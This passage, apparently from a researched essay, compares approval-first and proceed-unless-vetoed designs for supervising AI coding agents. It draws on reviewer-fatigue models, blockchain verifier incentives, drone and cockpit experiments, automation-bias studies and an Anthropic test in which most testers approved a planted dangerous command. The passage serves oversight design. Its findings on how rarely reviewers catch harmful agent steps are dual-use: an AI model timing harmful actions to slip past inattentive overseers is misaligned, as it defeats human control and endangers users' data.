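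Turan ran the model on 125 actions a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. As the guard sent more actions to the reviewer, fewer dangerous ones slipped past the guard, but more slipped past the tired reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent everything for review, and 42% got through when it sent 64% of the actions. With a capacity of 50, 39% got through under full review and 22% at the best setting, which sent 72% of the actions for review. With a capacity of 10, 69% got through under full review and 56% at the best setting.

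Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and says that the result follows from the assumption. The formula also has no term for rest, so a reviewer who takes a break comes back just as tired. Turan chose hard cases, and two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the exact percentages would not carry over to an agent that does harm once in a hundred actions. The model does show that a plausible amount of fatigue is enough to make asking about every action worse than asking about fewer.

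The same work also suggests that some actions are not clearly harmful or harmless. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than these simulated ones did, but any value for d depends on whose judgement of harm it uses.

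*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Hiring may not keep up for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that new staff add capacity in proportion to their number at best, while the load can compound. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that because agents' output grows with computing power but oversight depends on people, the share of actions that people can verify tends towards zero. More reliable agents would offset this only if the error rate fell faster than the number of actions rose. If an agent takes three times as many actions and the harmful fraction halves, the number of harmful actions rises by half.

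### Why a rational overseer may stop reading

Even an overseer with plenty of time and energy may decide that notices are not worth opening. Reviewing one is worthwhile only if the review costs less than p·d·H, the probability that the action is harmful times the detection rate times the damage. For a programmer who costs $90 an hour, a twenty-second review costs 50 cents. With damage of $10,000 and a detection rate of 90%, reviewing is worthwhile until fewer than one action in 18,000 is harmful. With a detection rate of 13.6%, the threshold is about one in 2,700. Below these thresholds, reviews cost more than they save, so it is reasonable for the overseer to stop doing them.

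The answer changes if the damage falls mostly on other people. Suppose the agent might wipe a database that several teams share, and the programmer would lose only $100. At a detection rate of 90%, the programmer has reason to stop reading once harmful actions are rarer than one in 180, but the group would want the checks to continue until they are rarer than one in 18,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in code review, where skimming becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. There is some evidence that people adjust their effort like this. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction.

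Overseers can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who reviews drafts written by an AI. Finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets out wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, the worker should check each for about twelve minutes; at 1%, for less than one. Either way, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. In this model, a better AI reduces checking time but not the share of drafts that go out with errors, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and the worker stops checking.

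The worker has to know the error rate to choose correctly. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, the worker must check 352 drafts and find no errors. Drafts that went through because the timer expired do not count towards that total. Overconfidence can let errors through. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafting AI was ten times more accurate than it really was, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment supports the logic of the model, but it is weak evidence about people because the reviewer was an AI.

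### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain engineers have studied this problem in systems that accept a claim unless somebody challenges it. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. An optimistic rollup reduces the blockchain's workload by processing transactions elsewhere and posting the results to it. The results become final unless a checker proves an error during a challenge period. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, puts the usual period at seven days. That is about 20,000 times as long as Devin's veto window, but a long window does not give anyone a reason to check the results.

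Checkers earn a reward when they catch a false claim. If nobody makes false claims, there are no rewards, so checkers who want to make money stop checking, and false claims become safe to make. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma when writing about miners, who maintain the ledger and have good reason to accept other people's entries without validating them. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) attributes a temporary derailment of the Bitcoin network in July 2015 to the dilemma. In 2023, Landis thought it had not yet caused practical trouble for rollups, because they had not yet decentralised the job of posting results.

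*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyses the dilemma as a game between someone who posts a claim and someone who can check it. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a false claim exceeds the cost of checking divided by the sum of the reward for catching a false claim and the checker's loss if one gets through. Always checking is not a stable outcome, because the poster would then never cheat and the checker would be wasting money. Instead, the poster cheats at random and the checker checks at random.

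Surprisingly, a larger reward makes the checker check less often, because the other player forfeits more when caught and so cheats less. Adding checkers does not help either. In the paper's example, a false claim could steal $1 billion, and a single checker checks 99.9% of the time. With twelve checkers, each checks only about 44% of the time, so the chance that nobody checks is still about one in a thousand. A company that copies twelve colleagues into an agent's notices should not expect twelve times as much checking.

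Mamageishvili and Felten also note that when a checker posts nothing, either the checker found the claim to be true or never looked at it. An expired countdown is ambiguous in the same way. They propose requiring a reply at random times, so that only someone who has done the computation can tell whether a reply is due. A checker who skips the computation has to guess, and loses a deposit if the guess is wrong.

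Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, designed a simpler test. The system occasionally picks a checker, who must quickly supply two numbers that only someone who had processed the transactions would know, or pay a penalty. The checker stays attentive if the expected penalty for not checking exceeds the cost of checking. Ordinary fees do not affect the result, because a lazy checker collects them too. Lee finds that with ten checkers, a checking cost of 14 cents every ten minutes and a penalty of $498, each checker needs testing only about once every 75 days.

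Another approach is to plant errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that paying people to check does not ensure that they look properly, and that a bounty for errors does not attract people who expect to find none. Their system, TrueBit, therefore forces a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever reports it. The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that found nothing. They estimate that the whole system would cost 5 to 50 times as much as the original computation. Landis adds that checkers might learn who plants the errors and examine only that party's claims.

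Companies that pay people to check AI output face a similar problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. An AI that makes a tenth as many errors eventually requires about ten times the pay. More elaborate payment rules based only on accuracy cannot stop the cost from growing without limit. *When better AI makes oversight harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of earlier work on this paradox by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, says that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for correcting them, so that the motive to check depends on how many errors the company plants rather than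 how many the AI makes.

The idea could work for an agent's notices. If one notice in a hundred announced a fake harmful action and catching it earned $60, an overseer who caught 90% of the harmful actions they reviewed would gain an average of 54 cents per review, slightly more than the 50 cents each review costs. The software would have to block the fake action even if nobody objected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known failures for a different purpose, to measure whether reviewers catch them. In a notify-and-proceed design, the share of planted actions that the overseer stopped would be a direct estimate of a·d, which can't be estimated from the log of expired timers.

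The comparison has limits. A rollup's checker runs a program whose output either matches the claimed result or doesn't, whereas an agent's overseer has to judge whether an action is wise. Most overseers are users who have paid for the agent, and few would put down a deposit that they would lose if they missed a test. Planted notices also add to the queue, so they suit a company with paid reviewers better than a programmer working alone.

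### Setting the default by reversibility

H is the easiest quantity in the model to judge before an action runs. A developer rarely knows p, a or d for a particular notice, but can tell that renaming a file is easier to undo than wiping a database. H also varies widely. With p at 1%, a at half and d at 90%, waiting is worth $45 when the damage would be $10,000, and 9 cents when it would be $20. A countdown can be justified even for an agent that gets one plan in ten wrong if a wrong plan wastes only $50 of effort, because waiting is then worth $2.25 with the same a and d.

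Being able to undo an action works like a second veto window after it happens. A programmer who misses the countdown can still object after lunch. This helps only if someone spots the mistake, and a person who ignored the notice may overlook the effects too. For a reversible action, H is therefore the effort of undoing it plus the damage it does before anyone finds out.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental agent whose developers label each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file always is, so the user must approve it. Clicking a button might be, depending on the button, so a language model decides whether to ask. None of these rules involves a countdown. The language model could misjudge an unfamiliar button.

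Other developers classify a tool by whichever of its possible effects is hardest to undo, as in *L3M* (2026). There, a tool that runs arbitrary commands counts as irreversible, so by default a reviewer looks at every use of it. This is cautious, but a coding agent may run such commands constantly, and the requests would lengthen the queue and tire the reviewer. Tools with narrower powers would let more routine work run without a request.

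An undo button can also give false reassurance. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that developers should judge reversibility by an action's consequences, because restoring a local file does not withdraw a software release and cancelling an operation does not delete data that someone has already copied. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) distinguishes exact restoration, compensation (making up for an effect without erasing it), difficult recovery, and irreversible effects. To claim that an agent can restore what it changed, a developer needs the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way of doing so, and protection for any work done since. The action must also have had no irreversible effects outside the system.

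*Can You Undo It?* tested some of its classifications and found exceptions, including one in Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. On recorded agent activity, its approval rules covered more of the relevant actions but slightly increased the number of requests about harmless ones. Sorting actions by reversibility may therefore target approval requests better without reducing their number.

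A countdown is easiest to defend for an action that someone can undo completely and easily, and whose effects they are likely to notice. Irreversible actions with high stakes call for ask-and-wait, but requiring approval achieves little if the reviewer misses most harmful actions. At a detection rate of 13.6%, it still leaves $86.40 of every $100 in expected damage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends more evidence and more independent review before actions whose effects are harder to repair.

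## Experiments that compare asking first with proceeding unless stopped

Calculations about a veto window depend on people checking equally well whether their silence stops an action or lets it go ahead. Human-factors researchers have compared the two designs directly, mostly by having people supervise simulated drones. The groups were small, and the results conflict.

### Supervising four drones

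Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception for people supervising up to four drones. Performance and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, were best under management by consent. Later accounts of a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and others conflict. Cummings and Mitchell (2007), in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that it found no difference. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, reports that management by exception led to a higher workload and poorer performance than management by consent.

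Cummings and Mitchell fault both studies for applying one level of automation to the whole job of controlling a drone, which involves keeping it in the air, steering it along a route and carrying out its mission. If people do better when the system asks first, it is hard to tell which part of the job improved.

Their own experiment kept the flying and navigation the same for everyone and varied only the help with the mission. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones that had to destroy targets within set time windows. Three people worked at each of four levels of help:

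- The manual group saw the schedule as a table.
- The passive group saw it as a coloured timeline.
- The active group had the same timeline, and the software also highlighted periods when the operator might be overloaded and recommended changes.
- For the "super-active" group, the software armed and fired the weapons itself. A box appeared up to thirty seconds before each of these actions, with a countdown, and the operator could veto the action.

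In the other three groups, a drone circled its target until the operator gave the order, so silence prevented the strike.

Everyone flew two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected events, such as a new target or a drone failure, and one with thirteen. In the quieter mission, the level of help did not significantly affect scores. In the busier one, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group that received recommendations, but not significantly higher than the groups with the table or the plain timeline.

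Cummings and Mitchell treat the recommendation group as the closest to management by consent, which would make asking first the worst of the four designs. But the match is loose, because the software suggested changes to the schedule, whereas a true consent design would have proposed each shot and waited for approval. The group did badly mainly because the highlighted warnings drew people into rearranging distant parts of the schedule while their drones needed attention. This result is weak evidence about approving single actions, but it illustrates that consulting people gives them more to do.

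The experiment also counted how often operators destroyed targets that had been taken off the list, a mistake that a veto should prevent. During each mission, commanders removed some targets and announced the change in a chat window, with an audio alert. An operator in the veto group then had to change the drone's plan or stop the shot. The four groups together destroyed eight removed targets, seven of them in the busier mission. The veto group made more of these errors than the timeline and recommendation groups. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that, because of automation bias, operators were content to let the computer fire without checking each shot against the updated orders.

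The evidence for this is weak. People using the table, who fired every shot themselves, also made more errors than the two middle groups. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the same experiment, gives a p-value of 0.878 for the differences between groups, so chance could easily explain them. The veto group had three members, each with nominally five chances to make such an error. According to the report's summary, the veto design led to more catastrophic events, but the data don't support so firm a finding.

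The veto group had fewer buttons to press but still had little attention to spare. They took about as long as the manual group to answer questions from their commanders, and longer than the other two groups. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan suggest that people have to work harder to stay informed when they are not carrying out the actions themselves. Observers still rated the veto group's understanding of the current situation the highest. But the rating depended partly on how long drones circled a target because the operator had lost track of them. Software that fires automatically prevents many of those delays, so the rating probably overstates how well the veto group understood the situation.

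Losing track also limits how many drones one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimated this limit with a model that included the time drones spend waiting for a human. The delay before an operator realised that a drone needed help cut the predicted capacity by 36%, even under management by exception, which should shorten the queue for the operator's attention. A programmer supervising several coding agents may face the same problem, since they can use a veto well only if they have kept up with what each agent is doing.

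### A fifteen-second timer

Reynolds tested a design much closer to Devin's. Twenty-four university students, a third of them training as pilots and a third as air traffic controllers, supervised a simulated drone that photographed vehicles on the ground. Software that was 80% reliable put a red box around the vehicles it classified as threats. The student had to check each image and correct any errors in the boxes, while watching for intruding aircraft and for a warning light about the drone's condition.

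Each student flew one 15-image mission under each design. Under consent, an image stayed in the queue until the student accepted or rejected it. Under exception, the computer processed the image after 15 seconds unless the student acted on it first. A student who needed longer could press a hold button, which reset the timer to 15 seconds.

Reynolds expected consent to be more accurate and exception to be faster. Neither happened.

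| Average result | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time to process an image | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Time to deal with the warning light | 8.4 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Reynolds also found no significant differences in how the students rated their workload and situation awareness. Assuming the software alone would have judged 80% of the images correctly, the students fixed roughly three-quarters of its mistakes under both designs.

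The timing probably explains the result. A student needed less than four seconds for a typical image and had fifteen, so the timer can't have run out often. When the attended share is close to 100%, both designs should stop nearly the same fraction of errors. The experiment is good evidence that a countdown does little harm when people are at the screen, have been told to check everything and have about four times as long as they need. Devin's user may meet none of those conditions. The study was also small, and with only 15 images per mission, a single mistake changed a student's score by nearly seven percentage points, so it could have missed a modest difference.

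Workload could account for some of the disagreement between the experiments. Cummings and Mitchell found differences between their designs only in the busier mission, and Reynolds's students had a fairly light task. *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio* (Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi, 2009) suggests that drone systems may need to adapt their level of automation to the number of vehicles each operator has. This makes sense if operators have time to read requests only when they are not busy. However, a system that switched from asking to proceeding whenever its operator was overloaded would stop requiring approval when the operator was least able to use a veto.

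Reliability is harder to assess as an explanation. Reynolds kept the software's reliability at 80% throughout. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the software followed its firing rules correctly and went wrong only because the orders had changed. An AI agent can fail in the same way if it carries out a sensible plan after a colleague has sent a message that makes the plan a bad idea. The overseer may be the only one who has seen the message, and would have to realize that it affects the plan counting down in another window.

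### Approving without noticing

The model overstates what requiring approval guarantees, because it counts every notice under ask-and-wait as reviewed when the requirement only ensures that someone answers. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, examined what experienced people notice before they let an automated system go ahead.

Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict. Sometimes the instruction included incompatible goals, and sometimes the aircraft's automation was about to carry out the instruction incorrectly. The automation needed the pilot's consent, so a pilot who noticed the conflict could have refused. Pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure, and the action went ahead with their approval.

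The pilots did particularly badly when the automation was carrying out an instruction wrongly, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when it did more than they expected. Olson (2001) explains why in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. Pilots of highly automated aircraft now check specific instruments to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, rather than scanning them all, so they tend to overlook anything extra it does. For example, some flight computers delete all the height restrictions programmed for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't check for it.

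A programmer could easily read an agent's plan in the same way. Someone who asked the agent to fix a failing test will look for the fix, find it in the third step and approve the plan. They may not notice that the ninth step wipes a shared database, because they had no reason to look for that. Ask-and-wait would have held the plan until the programmer returned from lunch, but the programmer might still have approved it and lost the database.

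Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page with the information needed to detect an error still missed the error. The page was cluttered and full of similar-looking numbers. An agent's developer who recorded which plans users had opened would know more than one who recorded only expired timers, but would still overestimate how many mistakes those users could have caught. Listing a plan's unrequested effects before the steps the user asked for might help users catch more mistakes than a longer countdown would.

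Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation, combined with pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. Neither problem depends on whether the system waits for an answer. A pilot who misses a conflict when the system requires a decision would presumably also miss it when the system does not, and might not look at all. The experiment shows that a pilot's approval does not guarantee that the pilot has checked the action. It did not test a system that proceeds unless the pilot objects, so it cannot show that requiring consent is no better.

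This complicates the finding in *Automation management strategies* that airline pilots preferred consent. Of those pilots, 78.2% also said that automation had surprised them at some point. Their preference shifted under high time pressure, which is also when Olson and Sarter's pilots were especially likely to miss conflicts. When time is short, approval is therefore a less valuable check, and people are also less willing to give it. Neither design protects well against a mistake that the overseer has no time to find, which is a reason to avoid making consequential decisions in a hurry where possible.

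### What happens as automation increases

Chance can strongly affect the results of a single experiment with a dozen or two dozen people. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, including Cummings and Mitchell's, that compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that the result always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

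Performance tended to improve with more automation as long as the automation worked, with an average correlation of +0.51. When the automation failed and people had to do the job by hand, performance tended to be worse with more automation (−0.34). Situation awareness also declined on average (−0.29), though of the eleven studies that measured it, five found a loss, four no effect and two an improvement. People's own ratings of their workload fell only slightly as automation increased.

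The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that included both automation that helps people understand a situation and automation that helps choose what to do. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when people had to take over. A plausible reason is that choosing an action forces people to think about the situation, which they need to have done when something goes wrong.

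Ask-and-wait and notify-and-proceed are on the same side of that boundary, because in both designs the agent has already chosen the action when the person hears about it. If the boundary matters as much as these figures suggest, replacing a countdown with an approval button would recover only part of what the overseer loses by no longer making the plan. A programmer who sketched an approach and had the agent fill in the details would probably be better prepared to spot a bad step than one who approved a finished plan.

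In the meta-analysis, a failure meant that the automation stopped working and a person had to take over. A coding agent that carries out a bad plan is still working, so its user may not know that they need to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the choice of the 18 studies reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interactions, and they would rather develop design principles from observation. Software used by several teams is arguably complex in this sense, so the direction of the effects in the meta-analysis is a better guide than their size.

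### Why people leave defaults alone

Notify-and-proceed also makes going ahead the default. People tend to stick with defaults, even in serious matters such as organ donation, where some countries treat everyone as a donor unless they opt out and others require people to sign up. This tendency has several possible explanations, which have different implications for what a user's silence towards an agent means.

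One reason people may stay silent is effort. Opting out of organ donation may involve finding and completing a form, and some people who would prefer to opt out never get round to it. With Devin, most of the effort is in reading the plan well enough to know whether to press the button. If effort keeps users silent, their silence means they did not think the plan worth examining, and a clearer or shorter plan would make their silence more informative.

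A default can also look like a recommendation. Someone who is unsure about organ donation might assume that the government chose the default because it is the sensible option. A user might likewise assume that Cognition would not let Devin start after thirty seconds if its plans often went wrong. The user's silence then reflects trust in the company, not an independent judgement of the plan, so it would be circular for the company to treat that silence as evidence that the plans are good. The software could address this by telling users how often similar plans fail, or by removing the countdown when the agent is unsure.

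The remaining explanation is that a default sets a reference point, and people judge the alternatives as gains or losses from it. Stopping an agent that is about to start can feel like giving up progress, while the same doubt about a waiting agent is only a reason not to begin yet. Even a user who reads every word might therefore demand stronger evidence to stop a plan than to withhold approval from it. The detection rate would then be lower under notify-and-proceed, and the arithmetic would understate the value of waiting.

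Reynolds's students showed no sign of such an effect, since they were equally accurate under both designs. But they had orders to judge every image, and correcting a red box did not mean abandoning any work. Their two missions also differed in two ways, because the exception design both let the computer go ahead and added a time limit. A fairer test for AI agents would include a version that cancels the action when the timer expires, as Temporal's example agent does. If users who had read the plan stopped more of the bad steps in that version than in one where the agent proceeds when the timer expires, the difference would come from the default rather than the time limit.

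## Experiments on how well people catch an automated system's errors

A user who reads an agent's plan in time still has to recognise what is wrong with it. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the Second World War, using radar screens, aircraft gauges and X-rays of luggage. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test of whether people would catch a dangerous command from a coding agent, and most of them approved it.

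### Omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the automated system failed to flag. They make an error of commission when they follow the system although it is wrong, either without checking or despite better evidence. If an agent's plan doesn't mention that a change will break a website's login page, a user who doesn't think of this makes an error of omission. If the plan names the wrong file to edit, a user who lets the agent go ahead despite having the right file open on the screen makes an error of commission. Under notify-and-proceed, the user makes either error by doing nothing.

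Complacency means checking a system too rarely because one assumes that all is well. It describes how people pay attention and is separate from the errors they make. Complacent people make no error while the system works, and people who check diligently can still make an error of commission by trusting the system over the evidence.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka describes the design in a report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another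 six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while those with it missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted each one.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these results. A warning that an agent makes mistakes may therefore not make its users check more. The students who made the most errors tended to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

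The aid still improved performance overall, with 89% correct responses compared with 84% without it. But an agent that prevents many small mistakes could leave its user worse off if the user stops noticing the few mistakes that destroy data.

### Steady automation and busy people

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether automation makes people complacent. Twenty-four adults steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions and fixed those it detected. Participants had ten seconds to catch any malfunction the computer missed. If they didn't, it disappeared and counted as an error. The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable, but also to focus on the steering and the fuel.

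Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some people, the computer always detected the same number per block, either 14 or nine. For the others, it alternated between these two levels. After the fourth block, the people with changeable automation were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while those with steady automation caught far fewer. Near the end of the experiment, the computer stopped detecting malfunctions altogether, and the people with steady automation improved but did not catch up with the others.

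Within the steady group, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 faults or only nine. People seem to have formed an opinion of the computer early and stopped revising it, even when the computer was missing nearly half of the faults.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a fuller account with 40 participants, found that the gap opened after about 20 minutes. When watching the meters was their only task, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was steady.

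The result from the single-task version bears most directly on AI agents. An agent's user normally has other work to do. A company that wanted a high detection rate could give someone the sole job of reviewing notices, but that would cost more, and long spells of reviewing cause their own problems. Making the agent less consistent would also keep people alert, but the agent would then make more mistakes.

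In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Experience may help a programmer understand a bad plan, but only if the programmer examines it.

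### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People are bad at watching for rare events, even without automation to rely on. During the Second World War, British airmen who searched radar displays for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. According to Noyes's short history of the field, Mackworth's participants watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring by tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

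People in such experiments often remain able to tell a signal from the background, but they want more evidence before they report one, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. Their false alarms fall too. They seem to lose sensitivity mainly in very demanding conditions, such as when events come quickly and the signals are hard to distinguish.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* also reports that people detect fewer signals when the events they must inspect come faster, even if the proportion that matter stays the same. Irregular timing makes detection worse too, because people cannot rest between events. An agent that sends many routine notices at unpredictable times would create both conditions.

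Notices have an advantage over radar screens because they alert the person when to look. Workers who inspect one image after another are therefore a closer comparison to people who review notices. CASRA (2018), a research centre for airport security, cites a study of X-ray screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline became steeper as the shift continued.

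People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even from the start of a search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers watching for road hazards.

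The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A particular kind of agent error can also be much rarer than errors in general. For example, one action in a hundred might be harmful, but only one in ten thousand might wipe a shared database. A user who has learned to catch the agent's usual mistakes could still miss the action that wipes the database.

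Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses may come from habit, when people who keep answering "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly. Such a habit would affect approval buttons more than countdowns, which require no answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. That explanation applies at least as well to countdowns as to approval buttons, since a countdown runs out whether or not the person is paying attention.

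### One dangerous command for 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for approval before running commands that could change things. In "auto mode", a separate classifier checks each action instead, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing this classifier with human reviewers.

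Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

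The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved and 137 that a tester had refused. It allowed only six that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

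In this experiment, adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer starts at 100% detection and never falls below 20%, so the testers' rate was below the model's minimum even early in a session.

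The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different commands and mostly different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, or whether it randomized when the command appeared. The fall is also consistent with the effect of rarity, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another.

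### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default for most subscribers, and says the mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. The 13.6% figure comes from more than a thousand testers, so its margin of error from chance is about two percentage points. That margin doesn't account for any effect of how Anthropic designed the test.

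The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes. The missing false-alarm rate matters much less for the finding that people missed most of the dangerous commands than for the claim that the classifier outperforms them.

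The testers may not represent ordinary users. They had no code of their own to lose, and might have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do serious harm. Developers working on their own projects could be more careful. But people who know someone is evaluating them often try harder. Anthropic describes the testers as professional testers in its text and as developers in its chart, so it is unclear how much programming experience they had.

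The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous actions through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. The low human score is easier to believe than Anthropic's other claims, because it agrees with what psychologists found in experiments with gauges and X-rays.

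### From a click to a countdown

The experiment tested an ask-and-wait design, so every tester had to notice the prompt and answer it, and 86% still let a dangerous command through. Under notify-and-proceed, a user can miss the notice, and a distracted user can let the command run without clicking anything. There is little reason to expect users to be more vigilant under that design.

However, these results don't give a detection rate for notify-and-proceed, because a click does not show whether the tester read the command. The detection rate is 13.6% only if all 1,053 testers read it. If only half did, those who read it caught about 27%, and inattention was as much of a problem as poor judgement. Inattention needs a different remedy, because a clearer description of the command helps only people who read it.

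The two designs could also affect people differently. A prompt that blocks all progress gives the user a reason to get rid of it quickly. A countdown removes that pressure, so a user might ignore the routine notices and study the few that look alarming, or might ignore all of them. Anthropic's testers faced no countdown, so their clicks aren't evidence for either possibility.

Devin's notices are also whole plans rather than single commands. Users may take plans more seriously, since in ordinary use of Claude Code they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. But they may reject a plan just because they want a different feature, and a harmful step is easier to overlook in a long plan than in a prompt that shows only that step. A direct test would put the same dangerous step into plans with an approval button and plans with a thirty-second timer, and record who opened the plans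 and who objected.

### Warnings, colleagues and accountability

Skitka's NASA report describes a second experiment that tested several versions of a simple remedy, telling people to check. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the automated aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

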